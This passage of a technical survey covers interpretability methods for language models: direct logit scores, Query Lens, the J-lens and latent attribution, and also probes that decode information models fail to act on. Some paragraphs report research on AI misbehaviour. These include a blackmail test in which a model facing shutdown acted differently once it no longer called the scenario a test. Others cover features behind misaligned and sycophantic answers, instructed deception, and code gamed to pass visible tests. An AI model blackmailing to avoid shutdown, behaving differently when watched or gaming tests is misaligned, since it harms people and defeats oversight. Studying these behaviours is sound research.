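Direct scores therefore gave some indication of how cleanly a feature would steer, but they were not reliable by themselves. Duan also found that no single predictor worked best in every model.

### Comparing scores between good and bad outputs

A contrastive direct score compares the same feature on two sets of prompts, for example those where a model answers truthfully and those where it makes something up:

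$$\text{contrast} = \left(\bar f_{\text{false}} - \bar f_{\text{true}}\right)\; d \cdot (\tilde u_A - \tilde u_B)$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average activation on each set. Token $A$ could be the first token of a confident answer, and token $B$ could be the first token of an admission that the model doesn't know. The formula leaves out the normalisation scale for simplicity. The score Gong and colleagues used for tool calls has the same form, with the tool-call vector in place of the two tokens.

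Like the tool-call score, this score excludes features that contribute equally in both cases, but it is still a correlation. False answers might more often be about obscure people. A feature for obscure people would then score highly if its decoder direction happened to favour a confident answer.

An ablation that reduces false answers doesn't fully solve the problem. For example, two hypothetical features could each add 0.5 logits in favour of a confident answer per unit of activation.

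| | Activation, false answers | Activation, true answers | Contrastive score | Direct loss if ablated, false answers | Direct loss if ablated, true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 logits | 4 logits |
| Feature 2 | 3 | 1 | +1 | 1.5 logits | 0.5 logits |

Ablating feature 1 would probably prevent more false answers than ablating feature 2, even though feature 1's contrastive score is zero, because it would make the model less willing to answer at all. Feature 2 is more specific to false answers but also supports some true ones. To call either feature a driver of hallucination, researchers would need to show that ablating it reduces false answers much more than true ones, and more than ablating similarly active features does. If the effect is much larger than the direct loss, later layers also contribute.

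### When steering is a logit edit

Steering a feature can succeed merely by adding to the chosen action's logit, so success doesn't show that the feature represents a state the model uses to decide. Xiao and Wilson (2026) intervene just before the output in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, which makes this possibility easy to see.

Some of these experiments use small networks that play games and choose among the legal moves. A matrix $W_c$ turns the network's final hidden vector $h$ into a logit for each move, measured relative to the average over legal moves. Xiao and Wilson factor the matrix as

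$$W_c = U \Sigma V^\top$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the amounts by which the output stage amplifies different directions. They train SAEs on the coordinates $r = UV^\top(h-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average hidden vector. These coordinates keep every direction that can affect the choice of move but remove the unequal amplification.

To steer, they convert a change $\delta r$ in these coordinates into a change $VU^\top \delta r$ in the hidden vector. The change in the logits is then

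$$\Delta \ell = W_c V U^\top \delta r = U \Sigma U^\top \delta r$$

For a given set of legal moves, the same $\delta r$ adds the same amounts to the logits regardless of the position in the game. Adding those amounts directly to the output, without using the network's hidden state, would give the same result. Features in these coordinates have no indirect effect, so the direct score captures their whole effect on the logits.

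In a bargaining game, Xiao and Wilson combined 24 decoder directions from a dictionary of 192 and compared this with steering the logits directly, without an SAE. The combination closely approximated direct steering. This isn't surprising, because they could give each direction a positive or negative weight, and the dictionary included one fixed direction for each move. They note that the test doesn't show that any naturally active feature represents a meaningful concept. In the card game Goofspiel, a combination of two directions had a smaller effect than the best of their random control dictionaries.

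The same concern applies to steering inside a language model, where a vector can have both direct and indirect effects. A steering vector $v$ can be split into a part along the action token's advantage over its alternative and a perpendicular part:

$$v = (v \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w + v_\perp, \qquad w = \tilde u_A - \tilde u_B$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length one. With the final scale fixed, $v_\perp$ has no direct effect on the difference between the two tokens' logits. If steering with $v_\perp$ alone still changes the action, later layers must be responding to it. If only the part along $\hat w$ works, the experiment gives little evidence of a learned state, although even that part can affect later layers.

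By the earlier estimate, only about a tenth of the Qwen3-8B tool-call vector's effect on the call token is direct, so the vector doesn't seem to be just a logit edit. In contrast, the effect of Jacopin's feature for "black" in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B is almost entirely direct.

Xiao and Wilson's experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B also show why a successful change to one token's probability may not carry over to longer text. In the first experiment, the model chose one of six emotion labels for a sentence while the researchers steered it towards a known target label. They expressed each result as a share of the largest increase in the label's probability possible under a fixed limit on the overall change to the output. On 360 test sentences, learned directions beat the best fixed or random control by 7.73% of that maximum, with a positive result for all five SAEs.

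Even this result depended on how the SAE was trained. In a separate comparison on sentences already used during development, dictionaries in the same coordinates had an average advantage of only 0.15% after much longer training.

They then tried to steer the sentiment of freely generated 32-token passages. They trained one set of SAEs on activations from film reviews and another on activations from text the model had generated itself. The learned directions didn't clearly outperform random ones in either case. The label and sentiment experiments used different targets and SAEs, so the difference in results may not be due to the change from one token to many. But each generated token changes the context for the next one, so a direction that reliably raises one label's logit may not control the sentiment of the following 32 tokens.

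## Scores that include the later layers

The earlier formula for the effect of a small change to a feature includes the later layers, and researchers can work it out one attention or MLP part at a time. If the stream changes by a small vector $v$, the next part adds a response $J_1v$, where $J_1$ describes how sensitive that part's output is to its input. The change is now $(I + J_1)v$, where $I$ stands for leaving a vector as it is. If $K$ such parts follow the feature, the logits change by this much per unit of activation:

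$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial f} = U^\top (I+J_K)\cdots(I+J_2)(I+J_1)\,d$$

Here $U$ contains the unembedding vectors. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route to the output. Taking $I$ from every bracket gives the direct term, $U^\top d$, which omits the final normalisation. For the second feature in the toy model, the direct term favours neither token, and the route through the later neuron adds 0.4 logits in favour of acting.

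In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to dictionary features. A feature with twenty layers after it has about a trillion routes to the output. The calculation covers them all without listing them, by carrying one vector forward and adding each part's response in turn. This takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass through those layers. The sensitivities depend on the text, so the team computes them on a sample of about 33,000 tokens.

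They also run the calculation backwards, from the encoder vector to the input, to find which replacement for the current token would most increase the feature's activation. This gives each feature a list of tokens that activate it and a list of tokens it promotes.

### When the extra terms help

The team tested each 25-token list by comparing it with tokens observed when running the model. For the input side, these were the tokens that most activated the feature in real text. For the output side, they were the 25 tokens that rose most in rank when the team steered the feature on 100 neutral openings. The table gives the percentage of the observed tokens that each list contained.

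| Model | Input, direct projection | Input, Query Lens | Output, direct projection | Output, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The big gains are on the input side, but the output side matters more for actions. On the output side, even the best list contained only about four of the 25 tokens that steering promoted.

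The benefit of including the later layers depends on how far the feature is from the output. For Gemma-3-1B, Lee and colleagues compared the direct score with the full formula and with a shorter version that allows each route to pass through only one later part.

| Layer (of 26) | Direct | One later part | All routes | Variation between contexts, all routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
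| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.20 |

The last column would be 0 if the feature had the same effect in every context and 1 if its effects had no common component. A value of 0.89 means the average effect accounts for 11% of the mean squared size of the individual effects, so most of the feature's effect at layer 7 depends on the text. Near the output, the direct score is the best of the three because the extra terms add more noise than information.

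Three separate samples of text gave largely the same Query Lens lists for GPT-2 small, so the average is repeatable. It could still be a poor description of what a feature does on one prompt.

Query Lens also makes some features easier to interpret. GPT-5-nano rated each list from 0 to 10 for how many of its tokens fit a single theme, and the average for output lists rose from 5.1 to 7.0 in Qwen3-1.7B and from 4.9 to 6.0 in GPT-2 small. In the published examples, the direct projection gives mostly word fragments where Query Lens gives words for one recognisable concept. But a coherent list can still be wrong. The "primary" feature that Arad and colleagues studied had a coherent direct list, but steering it made the model write "school".

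Intervening on a feature can identify the tokens it promotes as well as Query Lens does. For transcoder features in Qwen3-4B, setting the feature's activation to 5, rerunning the model and listing the tokens whose logits rose most found 7.5% of the promoted tokens, compared with 6.9% for Query Lens and 1.3% for the direct projection.

### Do layers respond to only part of the stream?

Lee and colleagues suggest that each later layer responds only to the part of a feature that lies in a small subspace specific to that layer. They call this subspace a channel. If they are right, a model could represent a state but fail to act on it because the state's direction lies outside the channels of the layers that control the action token.

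They tested this in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. For each of the 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, they took 1,000 features from the earlier layer, computed the later layer's response to each and fitted a linear map, limited to 64 dimensions, from feature to response. On features left out of the fitting, the maps accounted for 57% of the squared size of the responses.

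They then measured how much the subspaces of different maps overlapped, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Maps to the same later layer had an average overlap of 0.57, compared with 0.15 for maps to different layers. Two random subspaces of this size would have an overlap of about 0.08.

However, the overlap compares only the directions of the responses, so it shows that each layer writes its responses in a characteristic set of directions, whichever earlier layer the feature comes from. The hypothesis is about what a layer reads. Testing it would require comparing the maps' input directions, because a map can read from one set of directions and write to another. The experiment also does not show that the channels are narrow, because the researchers chose the limit of 64 dimensions.

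### A lens for words the model could say later

Query Lens starts from a feature. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses the same kind of derivative to find out which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers compute one matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

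The derivative measures how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final stream at position $t'$. They average it over 1,000 prompts, over every position $t$, and over $t$ and all later positions $t'$. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual output stage:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(U^\top\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

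This is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell = I$. The two agree closely in the last few layers, but the J-lens also gives interpretable words at depths where the logit lens doesn't.

For a single token $v$, this change replaces the unembedding vector $u_v$ with $J_\ell^\top u_v$, which the study calls the token's J-lens vector. Ignoring normalisation, a feature's extended score is then $d \cdot J_\ell^\top u_v$ instead of $d \cdot u_v$.

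Including later positions makes the lens suitable for detecting plans. After "The soldier marched into the night,", Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already gives "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing the "fight" vector with the one for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the new rhyme also changed the word before it.

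Because of the same averaging, a high score for the tool-call token would mean only that the state makes a call more likely at some point, on average over ordinary text. The next token might still be text. The sample may also contain few prompts with tools, and the average would then largely leave out how later layers respond when a tool is available.

### Swapping concepts

To test whether the model uses these vectors, the Anthropic researchers measure how much of each of two vectors an activation contains, then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" vectors changes the answer from 8 to 6.

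On 50 questions like this one, with the replacement concept chosen at random, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The vector for "ant" might already contain some of the vector for "6", in which case the swap would be editing the answer directly. To check, the team also swapped the answers' own vectors. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

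An experiment with two options comes closer to testing a choice of action. The prompt describes a series of earlier choices ending in A, tells the model that the last outcome made it happy or sad, and asks for A or B. At the final full stop, the lens gives words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" directions reversed the choice in both cases, although neither word was a possible answer.

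The study defines the J-space as the activations that can be produced by combining a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations, and most of the model's information about a concept lies outside it. To compare the J-space with the rest, the researchers found a concept's direction without using the lens, split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. The model's two tasks were to name an item it had thought of and to answer two-step questions like the one about spiders.

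| Swapped vectors | New item among the five likeliest words | New answer ranked first, two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space contained only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the first task and 10–15% in the second. The last row shows that even the part outside the J-space has most of its effect by changing the J-space in later layers.

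### Control from outside the J-space

In other tasks, the representations that affect the output lie outside the J-space. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a word's presence there doesn't mean the model is using it for the current output.

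Conversely, line breaks show that a state can determine an output token without appearing in the lens as a word. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text of a fixed width, almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When the researchers instead asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a character count represented in a few dimensions controls the newline token.

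Larger ablations divided tasks in a similar way. The team removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were hardly affected. Ablation harmed arithmetic much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered the same problems directly, probably because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

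### Objections to the lens

Anthropic published invited replies from outside experts in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that some representations are available for both report and reasoning, but doubt that the evidence yet shows one unified system, since different representations could have their effects through unrelated mechanisms. The original study also reports that J-lens vectors influence unusually many later components. Butlin and his co-authors point out that a method based on effects on the output should be expected to select influential vectors.

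Another limit is that the lens has only one vector per token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no vector of its own. "A tool is needed here" might be such a concept.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the self-repair study with Rushing, reproduced parts of the work in Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. On two-step facts, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, which are related by a simple direction. Adding "France" would then partly add "Paris", so the swap wouldn't test reasoning. He attributes his failed attempts with poetry and arithmetic to either a weaker model or mistakes in the experiment.

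He also questions the interventions on longer text. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The Anthropic researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda notes that the ablation may just stop the model from writing such words, and that their absence from its reasoning will change the text that follows. He still expects some real effect, but this experiment can't show whether the ablation changed the model's assessment of the scenario or only the words it could write.

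### Two answers to one prompt

OpenAI's method scores features against whole answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, wanted to know which SAE features (or latents) made a model more likely to give a harmful answer. Let $L$ be the log-loss of a given answer, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activation $a_t$ at prompt token $t$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

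$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts. This estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation's component along $d_i$ were set to its average. A feature scores highly when it is unusually active on the prompt and more of it would make the answer more likely. For simplicity, the method uses the projection onto the decoder direction and ignores the SAE's encoder.

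The researchers average the attribution over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the same average for a harmless answer to that prompt. Suppose a feature's projection is 6 on a one-token prompt and 2 on average. If the gradient along the feature is −0.05 for the harmful answer and +0.01 for the harmless one, the attributions are 0.20 and −0.04. The difference is 0.24, so the feature's excess activation multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by about 1.27.

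Both answers follow the same prompt, so the feature's activation is the same for both and only the gradient differs. The contrastive direct score in the previous section instead compares activations on different prompts and keeps the output tokens fixed. Latent attribution therefore identifies features that shift the odds between two possible answers, but it can't explain why the model sampled one and not the other.

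In the first case study, the model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of its answers to select 100 features from a dictionary of about two million, then projected these features onto the unembedding vectors to see what they might represent. The closest tokens included "outrage" for the top feature, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth, with "hacker", "satan" and "immoral" a little further down. These words describe a theme, and the model would not necessarily say them next.

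To check the ranking, the researchers steered with each of the 100 features, subtracting it in the misaligned model or adding it in a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the answers. They report that many of the features could change the behaviour in each direction, but they don't give a success rate. Compared with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models, more of these features worked and the average change was larger. The pattern was the same in a second case study, which used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs inappropriately.

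The same feature had the highest attribution and the strongest steering effect in both studies, increasing misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. Its closest tokens include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produces inflammatory text. The studies compared attribution only with activation differences, so they don't show that attribution would choose better features than a direct score.

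### Scoring one action token

The methods differ most in what they average over.

| Score | Cost | Dependence on the prompt | Linear approximation | Result for one action token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | One dot product | Activation and final scale | Final normalisation only | Direct contribution to the next token |
| Query Lens | About one pass through the later layers per feature and sampled context | Averages over sampled text | All later layers | Typical total effect of a small change |
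| J-lens | Many backward passes once per model, then one matrix product | Averages over text and later positions | All later layers | Tendency to produce the token now or later |
| Latent attribution | One backward pass per answer, for all features | Specific to the prompt and both answers | All later layers and the output stage | Estimated effect of resetting the feature to its average |

Computing the J-lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream. Nanda notes that ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand. His team took about an hour on eight H200 processors to process four prompts with a 397-billion-parameter model.

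Latent attribution is the easiest to adapt to a tool call, because each answer can be a single token. If the harmful answer becomes the call token $A$ and the harmless one the text token $B$, the difference in attribution becomes

$$\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)\;\nabla_{a_t}(z_A - z_B)\cdot d_i$$

At the last position, the gradient includes the direct route, so the direct score, measured relative to the average activation, is one term in this estimate. The estimate can also be nonzero at earlier positions, where the direct score is always zero. It includes the final normalisation too, so it could detect a neuron that acts by changing the model's confidence.

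A gradient describes the network only near its current state. If a later neuron switches on when a feature's activation exceeds 6, the gradient at 5 doesn't reflect that neuron's effect, even though raising the activation to 10 could change the action. Backup components that respond only to a large loss pose the same problem. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found should be easier to capture, since their response is roughly linear within the normal range.

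None of the three studies measured how well its score predicts the effect of an intervention on a tool-call token. The attention heads in Qwen3-8B would be a good test, since the same kind of gradient also works for a head's output. Patching ranked L25H6 above L33H29, but their direct scores ranked them in the opposite order. A useful extended score should match the patching order.

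## Clinical hazards and blocked moves: information that is decodable but not acted on

In some studies, a probe recovers a state almost perfectly from a model's activations, while the model behaves as if the information were absent. The two measurements may not be comparable, though researchers often call the mismatch a gap between what the model knows and what it does. A probe can also succeed with a direction that no later layer uses.

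### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient messages to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard and what to do about it. Physicians had labelled 144 of the messages as hazardous, for reasons such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction, and 256 as benign. The model answered in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

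By this count, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. A linear probe on layer 23 separated hazardous from benign messages with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the detection rate from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour.

The two figures measure different things. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random hazardous message above a random benign one, so it needs no threshold. The 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazards detected at one threshold, and is calculated without the benign messages. A model that flagged every message would have a sensitivity of 100% but an AUROC of 50%.

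Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.3% of the messages correctly and the model 70.3%, a gap of 26 points. Calling every message benign would score 64%. The comparison still favours the probe because it was trained on the physicians' labels, which the model did not have.

Part of the gap comes from the program that read the answers. The model often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which didn't match any phrase on the program's list. With a refined program, measured sensitivity rose to 72.9% and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39.

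The dataset may also make the probe's task too easy. One physician wrote 132 of the hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the benign ones were real messages from Medicaid patients. A classifier that only distinguished invented messages from real ones would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe already reached 96.4% at layer 0, so it may rely partly on wording and style. The published probe results pool the two sources and don't show how well the probe does on the physician-written messages alone. The model itself does perform poorly on those messages, where it flagged 47% of the hazards and 32% of the benign cases.

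### Attempts to correct the answers

Basu and colleagues tried several interventions on Qwen and on Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts. For each intervention, they counted how many previously missed hazards the model detected and how many it newly missed.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
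| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 SAE features set to their average on detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, same features set to twice that average | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 vector, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
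| Qwen, random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

In Steerling, random concepts did about as well as hazard concepts, so the changes probably came from disturbing the model in general. More than 99.9% of concept activations were below 0.01, which suggests the model makes little use of its concepts.

The result for SAE features is less informative than it looks. No SAE existed for this model, so the team trained one at layer 14 on 62,662 activation vectors from the same 400 messages. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors for a far smaller model. On an average token, 1,455 of the SAE's 16,384 features were active, so it wasn't very sparse. The team found 3,695 features whose activation differed significantly between hazardous and benign messages, and intervened on the top 20.

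Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but they didn't measure those layers' responses. The edit may instead have been too weak. Setting a feature to its average activation on detected hazards changes nothing if the feature is already that active on missed hazards.

The interventions at layers 22 and 23 are nearly the same, although the paper calls the first one activation patching. Each takes the average activation on detected hazards minus the average on missed hazards, scales it to length one, and adds it at the last token. At strength 1, they did no better than a random vector. At higher strengths, they corrected more misses than they lost detections, but there was no random control at strength 10. The team also built the vectors from the same 144 hazards used to test them. The results don't cover benign messages, so steering could have corrected some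 misses by making the model more likely to flag any message.

These vectors represent the difference between hazards the model flagged and hazards it missed, so they don't test whether the model uses the information the probe found. The layer 23 vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction from benign to hazardous messages. Since the program misclassified many adequate answers as misses, the vectors may also partly represent a choice of phrasing. In Qwen, only the SAE experiment intervened on hazard information itself.

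Basu and colleagues didn't score any feature against an output token, but they did apply the logit lens to the residual stream at the last prompt token. Even for hazards that the model detected, "911", "ambulance" and similar words had an average rank of 13,380 out of 152,064 tokens at the final layer. They conclude that the model handles hazards through distributed representations rather than token predictions. A simpler explanation is that this position predicts only the first word of the answer, which is seldom "911". Direct logit attribution at this position would have the same problem. It would be more useful at the point in the answer where an urgent recommendation and a routine one first differ.

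### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

The action is easier to locate in a task with four possible moves. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a 9-by-9 grid, where it had to collect a key and open a door to reach a goal. At every step the prompt showed the whole grid, and the model reasoned in text before choosing left, right, up or down.

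The team trained probes for the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The probes read either the last three tokens of the prompt or the last three tokens of the reasoning. The team multiplied the probes' probabilities and excluded impossible combinations to get a distribution $q(s)$ over the possible states $s$. They call this distribution the agent's belief.

To compare this belief with the chosen move, the team also needed to know which states the agent preferred. They fitted a value $g$ to each state so that the values predicted the model's own moves as well as possible. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $T(s,a)$, the belief-action gap for the chosen action is

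$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

This is the expected value the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its decoded belief. A second quantity, $I$, measures how much more the agent could expect to gain if it knew its state for certain before moving.

| Measurement | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position decoded | 34.8% | 13.1% |
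| Position decoded to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Key possession decoded | 100% | 89.5% |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The decoding accuracies are for states the probes were not trained on, and the other rows cover all 3,194 decisions. The gap narrowed by over 40% while the decoded belief became less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the action more consistent with the belief without making the belief more precise.

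However, a less precise belief can reduce the gap by itself. Suppose the agent could be in either of two cells, and the values of its moves are as follows:

| Move | Value in cell 1 | Value in cell 2 | Expected value, 75% cell 1 | Expected value, 50% cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Right | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

An agent that moves right has a gap of 1.0 under the first belief and 0 under the second. Blurring the belief removes the gap and raises $I$ from 0.5 to 1.0 without changing the agent's move. The real data also show a smaller gap and a larger $I$, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the blurring.

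The value model adds further uncertainty, since it predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, on states left out of its training. The team also fitted the two sets of values separately, so a gap of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in both. Even if the position is harder to decode from the last reasoning tokens, it may not be lost, because attention can still retrieve it from the prompt.

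### Three moves into a wall

Okcu and colleagues also examined three decisions in which the agent moved towards a blocked cell. When they separately asked the model whether that cell was a wall, it correctly answered yes in all three cases.

These examples were chosen from known failures, so they don't show how often this happens. The question also came in a separate run, so the model may have worked out the answer only because someone asked. In another comparison, on 15 states, the model's reports about neighbouring walls were always right, while probes on activations from the original decisions were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Some of the reported information may therefore have been absent, or harder to decode, when the model chose its move.

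The team intervened on both the reasoning text and the activations to find out what controls the move. Adding a sentence saying that the second-choice move was correct changed the choice in at least 90% of cases, unless the model already gave its eventual move a probability of 95% or more, in which case the choice changed 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

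Changing the activations of up to 12 final reasoning tokens had much less effect. Steering produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random vector of the same length did. Replacing the activations with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The team chose these tokens because a probe there could predict how decided the model was, but that doesn't determine which move it favours. The rest of the reasoning also remained in the context and still supported the original move.

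### Contradictions that the model acknowledges

Some models state the relevant information in their answers and still give unsafe advice. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models that retrieve documents before answering. The team held four-turn conversations on subjects such as health and finance, and added misleading documents to the collection the models searched. The third turn asked the model to reconcile conflicting evidence, and the fourth asked for a recommendation.

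Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged the conflict most often, in 51% of conversations, but an automated judge rated 67% of its final recommendations as dangerous. Mistral-7B acknowledged the conflict only 12% of the time and had the lowest rate of dangerous recommendations, at 18%.

The absolute figures are unreliable. The automated judge labeled 41% of a sample as dangerous, while people labeled 15% of it that way, often because the judge misclassified discussions of risks as dangerous advice. The test for acknowledgement searched for keywords, and "however" accounted for 41% to 68% of the matches. Human labels still supported the main result. In each of four models, the rate of dangerous advice differed by no more than about two percentage points between conversations where the model acknowledged the conflict and those where it didn't.

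Prompting increased acknowledgement of conflicts more reliably than it improved safety. When the prompt explicitly allowed uncertainty, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged conflicts 87% of the time, and its human-rated danger fell from 15% to 8%. With the same prompt, Llama-3-8B's acknowledgement rate rose from 24% to 92%, but its automatically rated danger also rose, from 39% to 47%.

Yu and colleagues propose that the failure occurs when the model selects an action, but their evidence from inside the model is limited. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the third turn predicted whether the fourth answer would be dangerous with 64.5% accuracy (chance is 50%). It worked best at layer 0, so it may be using features of the prompt rather than any recognition of the conflict. The model's attention to words such as "conflicting" was also two to four times as high when the advice was dangerous, but attention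 alone doesn't show how those words affected the answer. Yu and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational and call for patching experiments.

### What a probe reads and what the model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) checked whether the SAE features behind a successful probe also drive the model's answer. They told Gemma-2-9B to respond "True" or "False" deceptively to factual statements. A probe direction $w$ at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 98%.

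They ranked the features in two ways:

$$c_i = |w \cdot d_i|, \qquad A_i = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial (z_{\text{True}} - z_{\text{False}})}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

The first score measures how closely a feature's decoder direction lines up with the probe. The second measures how sensitive the model's answer is to the feature. This sensitivity includes every route through the later layers, not only the direct effect on the output. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features.

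The team then ablated sets of 16 features and measured how often the answer changed and how far the probe's output moved.

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe's output, including activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
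| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's output more than three times as far as the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. A probe's weights can therefore be a poor guide to which features control the model. Choosing features by gradient alone was no better, probably because the gradient doesn't account for whether a feature is active.

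However, the probe's direction was relevant to the model's answers, since removing all of it from the residual stream changed 18.1% of them. The most effective set of features in the table also came from the probe. The paper's title applies better to the alignment score than to the probe. Features high in both rankings also had a smaller advantage on statements that the team hadn't used for ranking. Ablating 28 of these features changed 12.2% of answers on those statements, compared with 8.5% for features ranked highly only by the probe.

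The ablations also did not make the model honest. In one test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The features seem to support the answer "True" whether or not it is correct. The study doesn't include the features' direct scores, which would show how much of that support goes straight to the output.

An SAE may also miss most of the signal a probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues tried their method on a probe in Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the original activations. Direct scores for those features would also omit the other 74%.

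### Four explanations for the same gap

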